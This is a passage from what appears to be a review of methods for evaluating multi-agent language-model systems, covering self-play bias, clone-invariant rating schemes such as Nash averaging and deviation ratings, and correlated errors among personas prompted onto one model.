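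The averages are similar despite errors in both directions. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Across all six levels, from zero to five simulated successes, the average gap was 15.1 percentage points. Part of the first discrepancy is probably an artefact, because the agent can fail a task five times by chance and would then do better on a rerun, even with the same simulated customer. Chance doesn't explain the second discrepancy so easily. The simulated customer was also a worse stand-in for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average gap of 20.3 points, than for speakers of Standard American English, with an average gap of 11.7 points.

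### Success with copies of itself

Self-play is the extreme case, in which an agent is paired with itself. This is convenient because it needs no other agents, but a good score can come from a fixed habit that happens to suit an identical partner.

Huynh and colleagues tested for this with a game about a shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a probability $p$ that they all lose everything. When everyone contributes a fair share of 20, each player keeps 20. When nobody contributes, each player keeps $40(1-p)$ on average. The group therefore does better with fair shares only when $p$ is above one half. People respond to the risk. In the original experiment with these rules, human groups reached the target in half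 of their games at a risk of 90% and in none at 10%.

Four of the five language models paid about a fair share at every risk above zero. The clearest case was Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose groups reached the target in every self-play game, with 99.7% of players paying exactly 2 units in every round. They did the same when the risk was zero and paying could only lose them money. The success rate would suggest perfect cooperation, but the model was apparently just dividing the target equally.

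The habit showed when the models played with other partners. Huynh and colleagues put each model with five players that followed fixed rules, and calculated the best response. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best response was the fair share that they tended to pay anyway. Groups of six Gemini players had no margin for error, though they never needed one in self-play. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. When the pool was one round of fair shares short before the final round, Qwen paid nothing 92% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Gemini.

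Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or of xAI's Grok 4.20 could still reach the target with the same partner because they contributed more than their share. But judging models by this ability makes the wasteful model look strongest. Grok groups also reached the target in every self-play game, but they kept an average of only 5 units per player, compared with Gemini's 20.

These results depend partly on the prompt, which never stated the player's goal. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini almost stopped paying at zero risk. They still paid the fair share at 10% risk, but a very cautious player might do the same. The experiment covers one game, with ten repetitions per condition, so it doesn't show how common such behavior is elsewhere.

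Self-play has a different problem in competitive games, where its win rates don't show how good a model is at either side. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) compared ten language models on 22 social games, including Werewolves, in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the villagers try to vote them out. When OpenAI's GPT-5-mini filled every seat, the werewolves won 37% of games and the villagers 63%. These figures have to add up to 100%, so they only describe the balance between the two sides when the same model plays both. Against other models, GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of their games.

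He and colleagues therefore left self-play out of their main tournament. They also found that a model's rating depended little on which other models it played. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts wins and losses into points, and recalculated each model's rating against only the strongest, the middling or the weakest opponents. The ratings moved by 8 points on average, while 200 points separated the first model from the last. This is good evidence that a mixed group of ten models can give stable ratings, but weaker evidence about unusual opponents, because He and colleagues grouped the opponents by strength rather than style.

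### Do agents cooperate less with strangers?

The widest comparison for cooperation is Affonso's (2026) *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 models and 38 games. One game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played against copies of themselves and against each other. Most cooperated with other models about as much as with their copies, or less, and Affonso describes self-play as an upper bound on cooperation for most models.

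Reciprocity would produce this result. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68.5% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 5.1% of the time after its partner had defected. If two copies of such a model both start by cooperating, they will tend to continue, while a single copy that meets a habitual defector will soon stop. Its cooperation rate therefore depends partly on its partners.

This complicates the study's headline result, that cooperation rates range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus was one of nine expensive models that played only against scripted strategies. Its opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Haiku's. If Haiku had kept its habits but faced Opus's mix of opponents, it would have cooperated in about 51% of those rounds instead of 37%. So some of the difference between Opus and Haiku, whose overall rate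 was 39.8%, may come from their different opponents. This estimate is rough because opponents that reciprocate also respond to the model. The low end of the range is more secure, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

There is also evidence that playing with unfamiliar partners can be harmless. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints, and the team can score up to 25 points. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had language models play while keeping their own notes on the state of the game. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini player and the rest o4-mini scored in between. Even in five-player teams, where Grok 3 Mini took only a fifth of the turns, it added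 about 1.7 points.

By contrast, agents trained on Hanabi by reinforcement learning can reach about 24 points with copies of themselves in the two-player game, but do much worse with unfamiliar partners. A likely reason is that they develop private codes during training, like Alice and Bob's letters, whereas general language models rely on conventions from the text they were all trained on. Ramesh and colleagues call their evidence preliminary because it involves only one pair of models.

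The scoring rules may also explain why mixed teams did well in Hanabi and badly in the shared-risk game. In this version of Hanabi, a team that makes too many mistakes keeps the points it has already earned, so a weaker partner lowers the score gradually. In the shared-risk game, one missing payment can make the group miss its target. Evaluators who test in self-play have the most reason to worry about tasks like this, where success requires every participant to do its part.

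### Testing with held-out partners

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, tested language-model agents with unfamiliar partners. It had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. The agents had to haggle over fruit, agree on a pub, organise a strike, negotiate an alliance between two villages, and play a series of small games on a reality show. Smith and colleagues, who ran the contest, wrote the background players to follow familiar human patterns, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperation only when others cooperate.

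Teams developed their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then scored the agents on 14 new scenarios with held-out partners. They placed the submitted agents sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, as in Melting Pot. The best agents then played with one another.

The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible score in each scenario to 1 for the best. Only five agents clearly beat the contest's baseline, a simple "rational agent". Scenarios that called for persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several participants reported that their agents had done much better in the development phase, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have been overfitted to that phase's scenarios. A test without held-out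 partners would have missed that drop. But the settings changed along with the partners, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from each.

To keep the contest fair for teams with small budgets, the organisers ran every submission on the same model, Gemma 2 with nine billion weights. Teams could change only the code around the model, such as its memory and the way it processed observations. The finalists therefore faced opponents with different code but the same weights, and a weakness in Gemma 2 itself could have affected all of them.

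### Distorted ratings

The third error affects comparisons between agents. Suppose one agent always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, with 1 point for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. If every agent plays each member of the population, including itself, all three average 0. If eight more copies of rock are added, paper beats nine opponents, ties with itself and loses to scissors, so its average rises to $(9 + 0 - 1)/11 = 0.73$.

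| Agent | Average with one rock | Average with nine rocks |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | 0.73 |
| Scissors | 0 | -0.73 |

The evaluator has only counted one opponent nine times, and paper and scissors themselves have not changed. In the same way, a buying agent that bluffs about a cheaper quote gains over one that doesn't if 18 of the 20 sellers believe the bluff.

The duplicates can be tasks instead of agents. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of Chatbot Arena, where people submit prompts and vote on which of two models answered better. Anyone could raise a model's rating by submitting many similar prompts that it handles well. The paper calls a rating method clone invariant if adding an exact copy of an agent or task leaves existing ratings unchanged and gives the copy the same rating as the original. Neither plain averages nor Elo ratings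 have this property.

### Nash averaging

In 2018, David Balduzzi and colleagues introduced Nash averaging, a clone-invariant method for two-player contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

The evaluator starts from a table of payoffs, where $G(a,b)$ is the average result of agent $a$ against agent $b$. The next step is to imagine two players who each pick an agent from the table, possibly at random, and want to win. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players pick each agent a third of the time. If there are several equilibria, Nash averaging uses the one that spreads the probability most evenly (the maximum-entropy equilibrium). Each agent's rating is then its expected payoff against the equilibrium mix $\sigma$:

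$$r(a) = \sum_b \sigma(b)\,G(a,b).$$

With one rock, every rating is 0. With nine, the equilibrium still gives rock a total probability of 1/3, or 1/27 per copy, so paper's rating is still $9 \times \tfrac{1}{27} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$. The extra rocks make no difference because a player could already pick rock as often as they liked with a single copy.

The method doesn't extend easily beyond two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Haggling doesn't fit, for example, because a failed deal can hurt both sides. Games like this can have many equilibria that imply different ratings, with no obvious way to choose among them, and finding one can take an impractical amount of computing.

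### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues avoid this problem by using a looser kind of equilibrium that works for any number of players and any payoffs. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of agents $a$, one for each player, with probability $\sigma(a)$. Player $p$ can accept the mediator's choices or commit in advance to a fixed agent $a'$. The average gain from committing is the deviation gain,

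$$\delta_p(a') = \sum_a \sigma(a)\left[G_p(a', a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\right],$$

where $G_p$ is the payoff to player $p$ and $a_{-p}$ stands for the agents that the mediator chose for everyone else. If no deviation gain is above 0, nobody has a reason to reject the mediator, and $\sigma$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium. At least one always exists.

The ratings come from making the deviation gains as small as possible, starting with the largest:

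1. Find the probabilities $\sigma$ that make the largest deviation gain as small as possible. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently.
2. Take the agents whose gains prevent that maximum from going any lower. Fix their gains at this value, which becomes their rating.
3. Repeat for the remaining agents, with the fixed gains held in place, until every agent has a rating.

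In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whenever the mediator tells a player to cooperate, that player would gain 1 by defecting instead. The largest deviation gain therefore can't go below 0, and it reaches 0 only if the mediator always tells both players to defect. The rating of "defect" is therefore 0. A player who cooperated anyway would get 0 instead of 1, so the rating of "cooperate" is -1. With nine copies of "cooperate" in the population, the average payoff of "defect" would rise from 2 to 2.8, but the deviation ratings would stay the same.

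The clones have no effect because a copy has the same deviation gain as the original, so adding it doesn't change the maximum gain. The copy also gives the mediator no new outcomes to choose from. The example also shows that the method rates agents by what serves a self-interested player, so a high rating doesn't mean that an agent is good for the group.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied deviation ratings to six language-model agents in four social dilemmas. In a version where players could first agree on a contract with payments between them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked fifth by average payoff but tied for third by deviation rating. They observed that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts and that GPT-4o and a small Qwen model occasionally defected, so the presence of these two weak agents lowered Claude's average payoff. The uncertainty is large because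 each match-up ran only three times.

They also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to whichever model earns more. In a public goods game with contracts, the Qwen model started with the second-highest payoff and finished with the second-lowest, although the model never changed. Huynh and colleagues also found that results depended on the population, in a simulation where agents copy more successful ones. The process favoured Qwen3-235B in a population of six, where it paid less than its partners and often made the group fail, but favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in a population of 30 at moderate and high risk.

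If the buying agent will meet nine rocks for every paper after release, the plain average is the better forecast of its results. A clone-invariant rating is for evaluators who have no reason to think the number of copies in the test reflects what the agent will meet.

### What clone invariance cannot repair

The guarantee covers only exact copies, meaning agents with the same payoffs against everyone. Even true copies rarely have identical measured payoffs, because the evaluator estimates them from a limited number of games. Suppose nine identical agents each have a measured score with a standard error of 0.1. The highest of the nine scores will be about 0.15 above the agents' true level on average, and a method that looks for an equilibrium will tend to put its weight on the agent with that score.

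Small differences between agents can also change their ratings a lot. Suppose agents A and B tie with each other, while C always beats A and always loses to B. Nash averaging puts half its weight on A and half on B, which gives C a rating of 0. If B now beats A by just 0.01 on average, all the weight moves to B, and C's rating falls to -1. Not every near-tie is this fragile, but an evaluator should recalculate the ratings on random subsets of the games before relying on them. Smith and colleagues did a related check for Concordia by comparing their Elo ranking with several voting methods, and the same three agents ranked highest each time.

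No rating method can make up for a behaviour that is absent from the population. In a population of nine rocks and one scissors, rock never loses, because there is no paper to beat it. Rock therefore ranks first by both average and Nash rating, and removing the duplicate rocks doesn't change that ranking.

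## Do personas prompted onto one model fail together?

Personas prompted onto one model mostly do fail together on tasks with right and wrong answers. In most experiments so far, giving agents that share a model different personas lowered the correlation between their failures only slightly. Where the correlation fell a lot, the personas seem to have differed mainly in how strict they were.

### What a prompt can change

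A persona prompt can change a seller's style, what it pays attention to, and how much evidence it requires before acting. The distrustful seller may ask to see the rival's quote, while the retired dealer takes the buyer's word for it. But both sellers run on the same weights, so they share the same knowledge and learned misreadings. Suppose the buyer produces a genuine quote for a cheaper part with a similar part number, and the model hasn't learned that the two parts aren't interchangeable. Both sellers will cut their prices for no good reason.

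Differences in strictness can lower phi without removing any shared mistakes. Suppose a strict seller and a lenient one are tested on 100 cases, and the model misreads 12 so badly that both sellers fail them. In some other cases the evidence is borderline, so the strict seller holds its price and the lenient one cuts it. Exactly one of them is wrong each time, and each is wrong in half of these cases.

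| Borderline cases | Failures per seller | Cases both fail | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 22 | 12 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 32 | 12 | 0.08 |

With 40 borderline cases, the sellers look almost independent, but they still fail the same 12 cases. Phi fell only because each seller made 20 more mistakes. An evaluator comparing personas should therefore check both phi and the cases that every persona fails.

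### A skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert

*More Debate, Same Evidence* tests three personas on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Chat. Each reads a claim and a fixed set of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The skeptic looks for contradictions and missing support, the advocate accepts paraphrases and direct inferences, and the domain expert checks that the evidence covers the relevant names, quantities and relations. They first answer independently, then read each other's arguments and may change their verdicts. A fixed rule, usually a majority vote, combines the verdicts.

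The 1,950 items come from six datasets, each with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. In one of them, Composed, each item combines four claims from another dataset, WiCE, and is supported only if all four claims are. The table shows the phi coefficients between the personas' errors. The last column gives the effective number of agents, calculated from each row's mean phi. The formula is approximate here because the personas may have different error rates.

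| Dataset | Panel accuracy | Skeptic and advocate | Skeptic and expert | Advocate and expert | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | 50.5% | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.1 |
| HaluEval | 82.9% | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.1 |
| RAGTruth | 65.8% | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| VitaminC | 85.3% | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| SciFact | 76.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1.4 |
| WiCE | 80.9% | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.4 |

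The advocate and expert personas fail together on every dataset, although their prompts describe different jobs. The skeptic sometimes differs from them, which the study attributes to "the harder entailment datasets" (WiCE and SciFact). Difficulty alone can't explain this, because the panel was least accurate on Composed, where the skeptic and the advocate were most alike.

A better explanation may be the number of borderline cases. On Composed, the panel called nearly every claim unsupported and recognised only 3.8% of the supported claims, which made up half the dataset. Apparently these claims failed even the advocate's lower standard, and personas that differ only in strictness give the same verdict when a claim fails both standards. WiCE tests fine-grained support, where a claim may paraphrase its evidence or go slightly beyond it, and the skeptic's and advocate's instructions conflict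 on such claims. When the two disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so frequent disagreement lowers phi. This explanation would also fit HaluEval if few of its items were borderline, but checking that would require each persona's verdicts, and the study reports only their correlations.

The second round of discussion added little. The study used embeddings to measure how far each second-round argument departed from everything in the first round, where 0 means no new content. Across about 61,000 arguments, the median was 0.068 and 95% were below 0.347. Embeddings can miss a short but decisive point, so these scores don't show that the discussion was useless. But the changes in accuracy suggest that the panel mostly shifted its standard of evidence. On RAGTruth, for example, it recognised 10.7 percentage points more of the unsupported claims than a single-agent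 reference did, and 6.7 points fewer of the supported ones.

### Rewriting the prompts

Poorly written personas could also produce correlated errors. To test this, the study had a language model examine the panel's failures and rewrite the prompts. Some searches changed one persona, and others changed several in turn. The searches produced seven alternatives to the original set, which the study compared on 120 new items, 20 from each dataset.

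The panel got 64 items right with the original prompts and 71 with the best alternative, which fixed seven errors and introduced none. The original panel had abstained on all seven, which counts as an error. The new prompts told the skeptic to reject claims that lacked support but to stop rejecting valid paraphrases. A second set of 120 items showed a similar gain of five percentage points. However, the first gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for testing seven alternatives, and results from repeated runs of the original prompts varied by about 3.3 points.

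The other 49 items, 41% of the total, stayed wrong under every set of prompts. The best alternative solved every item that any of the others solved, so voting among them would have solved no more. In 40 of the 49, the panel rejected a supported claim. Perhaps ten of these came from Composed, given how rarely the panel accepted its claims in the main experiment, and some of the 49 may have incorrect labels. The test covers only eight sets of prompts, all with the same three roles and voting rule, so a very different prompt might solve some of the 49.

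### Limits of the panel study

All of these results come from one model. The study compares the panel's accuracy with that of a single agent on a different model, GPT-5 mini. The differences range from a gain of 8.5 points to a loss of 4.4, but they don't show what the personas or the discussion contributed, because the model differs too. Against a reasoning model instead, the panel's 8.5-point gain on VitaminC became a small loss.

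This problem doesn't affect the correlations, but the study doesn't adjust them for difficulty, so some of the shared errors may be on items that any judge would get wrong. It also doesn't state whether the correlations are based on judgments made before or after the personas read each other's arguments. If they were made after, the discussion may have made the errors more alike.

The study's most important omission is a comparison between runs of the same persona. It ran each item six times to vary the speaking order, but it doesn't report how often the advocate's errors in one run matched its errors in another. The phi of 0.93 between the advocate and the expert might be as high as the phi between two runs of the same persona.

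### Repeated answers from one model

Other studies give an idea of that baseline. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. Each model rated every item ten times with the same prompt, using random sampling so the ratings could differ. On VerifyBench, a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the correlation between two ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt. Ten ratings were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

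For the three personas on GPT-5.5, the mean phi ranged from 0.54 to 0.91 across the six datasets. That is almost the same range, but the similarity is only suggestive because the tasks and models differ.

In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) had one model read a patient's case, pick five relevant medical specialties and play all five doctors. They compared how strongly the agents' errors correlated across cases when agents had the same persona and when they had different ones.

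| Model | Same persona | Different personas | Five agents, same persona | Five agents, different personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.690 | 0.648 | worth 1.33 | worth 1.39 |
| Gemma-4 MoE | 0.667 | 0.644 | worth 1.36 | worth 1.40 |

On this measure, replacing five copies of one specialist with five different specialists adds the equivalent of 0.04 to 0.06 of an independent agent. The confidence intervals overlap for both models, so the true effect could be zero.

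Yet the panels found more of the correct diagnoses. With Qwen, five specialists found 60.7% of them, compared with 53.1% for a single prompt and 53.7% for a vote over 35 repeated answers. One specialist going through the same procedure alone found 47.6%. Coburn and colleagues credit the mix of perspectives. A panel can do better despite the high correlations because it pools the specialists' lists, so a diagnosis can survive even if only one specialist listed it. But the comparison doesn't include five copies of one specialist going through the same procedure, so it can't separate the effect of different personas from that of having five agents pool and debate their lists.

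A search for flaws in the buying agent works like the pooled lists, because one unusual seller may expose a flaw that the other 19 miss.

### Adding more agents of the same kind

With correlations this high, a larger population helps very little. Bertalanič and Fortuna, whose agents shared a prompt as well as a model, described the correlation in a team of $N$ agents as

$$\rho_N = cN^{-\beta},$$

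where $c$ sets the level of the correlation and $\beta$ is how quickly it falls as the team grows. If $\beta$ is 0, the correlation never falls, and the effective number of agents can't exceed $1/c$.

$\beta$ was close to 0 for right and wrong answers on all three tasks, whether it was measured after debate, after agents had revised their own answers alone, or after they had read unrelated text. For the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, the ceiling ranged from 1.1 to 1.6 independent agents. On the two multiple-choice tasks, the correlation was already 0.96 and 0.92 before the agents had seen any other answers, so debate was not the main cause. At those correlations, 30 agents are equivalent to 1.04 and 1.08 independent agents.

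These experiments also suggest that tests on small teams can predict how larger ones will do. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the formula to the variety of answers in teams of two, three and five, and it predicted the results for teams of seven to 30 with an average error of 5.5% for the main model. A company could run the same test with five sellers before building 20, though nobody has shown that the formula holds for agents with different personas. A more capable model might also have a lower ceiling. On hard multiple-choice questions, $c$ rose from 0.85 to 0.96 when the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 replaced the 7-billion one.

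Results for numerical estimates are similar. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7%. If each answer had been as likely to be too high as too low, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Giving each agent its own reasoning instructions improved the estimates somewhat, but the gain wasn't significant after correcting for the number of interventions tested.

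### Do more varied personas help?

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested whether the problem is that personas are too similar. They wrote 50 unconventional personas, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, and prompted each of 23 open-weight models to debate questions as teams of three personas. For each model, they ranked all possible teams by how much their persona descriptions differed in the model's own embeddings, then tested 11 teams, from the most alike to the most different.

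The personas made the teams less accurate. The most similar trios scored lower than the same debate without personas, by 4.3 percentage points on school maths problems, 4.2 on academic questions and 7.3 on commonsense questions. More varied trios did slightly better, and the most varied recovered 2.9 points on the academic questions.

But more varied personas didn't disagree more. Across 92 combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between the variety of the personas and the disagreement in their first answers averaged -0.01. This makes the small recovery hard to interpret. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that varied personas make less correlated mistakes, but then their first answers should also have differed more often.

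They also suggest that playing a character uses capacity that small models need for the task. The loss was generally smaller for stronger models, so it may not affect the large models that an evaluator would normally use. But if an evaluator prompts a small model to save money, the personas may make the sellers worse without making them different from one another.

The content of the prompt seems to matter. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, gave 31 personas to each of three models and asked which of two stories was more like a third. Eighteen of the personas were practitioners with a particular way of reading, such as a postcolonial critic or a fact-checker, and 13 were lay characters, such as a taxi driver or a 16th-century pirate.

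| Model | Error correlation, practitioners | Error correlation, lay characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The practitioners' errors were less correlated than the lay characters' on all three models. This fits the idea that instructions about how to judge a case change a model's answers more than a character description does. With Gemma, the practitioners were also less accurate (71.0% compared with 73.1%), so some of the variety in their answers came from additional mistakes.

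Much of the variety behind the low figures for gpt-oss-20b came from random sampling, so the figures are less encouraging for prompting than they look. The published error rates imply that single answers from two of its practitioners matched about 61% of the time, which is about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. When Upravitelev and colleagues ran each persona ten times and took its most common answer, agreement among the 31 personas rose to 0.49 on the same scale. An evaluator could get the random part of this variety by running a single persona several times.

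For the other two models, agreement after this step was 0.72 and 0.73. Agreement among human annotators of the same benchmark was only 0.33, so the personas varied less than people did. The averaging probably explains part of that gap, because it removed the personas' random errors but not the people's.

### The comparison that would settle it

None of this shows that separately trained agents would do better. Testing this would require giving the same cases to several personas on one model and to several separate models, with similar failure rates in both groups, and reporting each group's failure correlations. The experiment should also run each persona more than once to show how much of the variety is random. No published experiment appears to have done all of this.

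The story experiment comes closest, because all 93 combinations of persona and model judged the same 200 items. Agreement across the 93 was 0.42, lower than within any one model. About a third of the pairs shared a model, and their agreement averaged about 0.65, which implies an average of only about 0.31 for pairs on different models. The choice of model therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of persona. But gpt-oss-20b was right only 57% of the time on a two-option question, and a model that is often close to guessing will disagree with any other. Error correlations between models would help separate this effect from a real difference in weaknesses, but Upravitelev and colleagues don't report them.

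*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that errors on the same questions correlate at 0.91 within a model and 0.59 between models, but the agents in that comparison had no personas. Models from different developers can also make similar mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and the larger of two Qwen models made more similar errors than the two Qwen models did.

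## How wide a range of behaviour can prompting reach?

Prompting can produce a wide range of behaviour, including behaviour that makes capable agents fail. But a model rarely shows that range when an evaluator simply gives it a list of characters to play, because the characters' answers cluster much more tightly than people's do. The widest populations so far have come from automated searches that try many prompts and keep the most useful ones.

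Range matters most when a task has no single right answer, as when the company wants sellers with many different bargaining styles.

### How much of the human range do personas cover?

*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models with 2,058 people in the United States who had answered the Big Five Inventory, a 44-question personality questionnaire that measures five traits, including extraversion and agreeableness. Each model answered the same questions while playing each of 1,144 personas, described by 26 attributes such as age, country and social class. A set of 44 answers is a point in a 44-dimensional space, so each population forms a cloud of points. Three measures, given here in their standard forms, describe the cloud.

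Coverage is the share of people who have at least one persona nearby. "Nearby" means no further away than the person's own $k$-th nearest human neighbour, a distance written $r_k(y_j)$ for person $y_j$. With $M$ people and personas $x_i$,

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\min_i \lVert x_i - y_j\rVert \le r_k(y_j)\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

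Uniformity describes how evenly the personas spread out. It uses the Hopkins statistic, which compares two sets of distances. Let $u_i$ be the distance from a random location in the space to the nearest persona, and $w_i$ the distance from a randomly chosen persona to its nearest fellow persona. Then

$$H = \frac{\sum_i u_i}{\sum_i u_i + \sum_i w_i}.$$

If the personas are scattered at random, the two kinds of distance are similar and $H$ is about 0.5. If they form clumps, most random locations are far from any persona while each persona is close to another, and $H$ approaches 1.

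Complexity is the number of independent directions in which answers vary around a typical persona, known as the local intrinsic dimension. When points lie along a line, doubling the distance from one of them doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a plane it quadruples the number, and in $m$ dimensions it multiplies it by $2^m$. The estimate works backwards from the distances $T_j(x)$ between a persona $x$ and its $j$-th nearest neighbour:

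$$\hat{m}_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

People's answers had a local dimension of 14.4, compared with 5.1 for the personas on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and 5.3 for those on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models' figures are close to five, the number of traits the questionnaire measures. That would make sense if the models derived every answer from a persona's five trait levels and added few of the quirks real people have, such as being sociable at work but silent at parties.

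However, some of the human figure may be noise, because people answer questionnaires carelessly and random answers add dimensions. Randomness had the same effect when the study's models wrote self-introductions. Those from MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, had a local dimension of 26.5, the highest in the study, but 83% of the variation was random. Three introductions by the same persona differed almost as much as introductions by different personas.

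The low coverage is harder to explain away. The personas on Qwen3-32B covered 64% of the people, those on Llama-3.1-8B covered 47%, and those on MiniMax-M2-Her only 6%. Xiao and colleagues also varied the population size from 50 to 1,100 personas and found that adding personas didn't close the gap with people.

Choosing models that follow their personas closely did not help either. Xiao and colleagues measured fidelity as the correlation between a persona's assigned trait levels and those in its answers. They also measured the gap between "high" and "low" personas on each trait, in units of the within-group standard deviation (Cohen's $d$). Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had an average $d$ above 6, and Qwen3-32B, with a fidelity of 0.94, reached 13.7. Scores on this questionnaire run from 1 to 5, so two groups can't be more than 4 points apart, and a $d$ of 13.7 implies a typical within-group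 standard deviation of less than 0.3 points. The model pushed the two groups towards opposite ends of the scale and gave the members of each group nearly identical scores.

A company that asked for ten tough sellers and ten soft ones might likewise get ten that never concede and ten that give in at once, with none in between. Each seller would still pass a check on whether it followed its persona.

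Llama-3.1-8B did worse on both measures after further training on role-play. The resulting model, CoSER-Llama-8B, had coverage of 16%, down from 47%, and its $H$ rose from 0.69 to 0.91. Yet it gave the most varied answers of all eight models on a test of moral reasoning. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model with varied answers on one task will also behave variedly in bargaining.

The models' self-introductions also left out much of what the personas specified. They mentioned gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%. Most of the eight models were open-weight, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and none was a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Collapse persisted from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, which suggests that size alone doesn't prevent it, but the largest proprietary models could still do better.

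### Many characters, one default choice

Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, tested what personas choose rather than what they claim about themselves in a questionnaire. The personas were based on 2,414 real people in Turkey who had answered the World Values Survey, so their variety didn't depend on a model inventing them. In each trial, 40 personas separately chose one of several options in response to a scenario. For comparison, Özkan asked the same model to give the whole population's distribution of choices in a single answer, and averaged three such answers.

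| | 40 characters asked separately | One request for the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the most popular option | 69% | 36% |
| Entropy of the choices | 0.77 | 1.46 |
| Equivalent number of equally popular options | 2.2 | 4.3 |

The last row is the exponential of the entropy, the same conversion the Vendi Score uses. The characters' choices were most concentrated in scenarios with one sensible answer, but they were also concentrated on questions of taste. In a scenario about food, 96% of the characters picked the same option.

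One explanation is that the model gives each character the answer most likely for someone like that. Suppose there are 20 sellers, some retired and some in need of cash, and 60% of each group would refuse an offer. "Refuse" is then the best guess for every seller, and a model that always makes the best guess will produce 20 refusals instead of 12. The group is unrealistic even though each answer is reasonable alone. Making the sampling more random doesn't help much. In Özkan's survey tests, raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 left the spread of the answers at about half the human spread.

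The 40-character experiment had no human answers to compare with, so it shows only that the two methods disagree. The survey tests did have human answers, and asking for the whole distribution brought the results 7 to 10 points closer to the human results on a 100-point scale for all three models. However, it also made the answers vary too much. Their standard deviation was 1.26 to 1.37 times the human one, compared with 0.40 to 0.56 times under ordinary persona prompting.

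A model may also have memorized the distribution. Özkan had a model predict a past national election from voters' values. When the model answered as separate characters, the largest party got 88.0% of the vote, compared with 42.6% in the actual election. When asked for the whole distribution, the model came very close to the official result. Özkan attributes this to recall, because the result was well known before the model's training ended.

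The company could ask the model what share of dealers would believe an invented quote, then instruct that share of the sellers to believe it. Özkan proposes a similar step, in which each character receives a response that fits both the distribution and the character's own profile. This approach only works for behaviours someone has thought to ask about.

### Searching for a wider population

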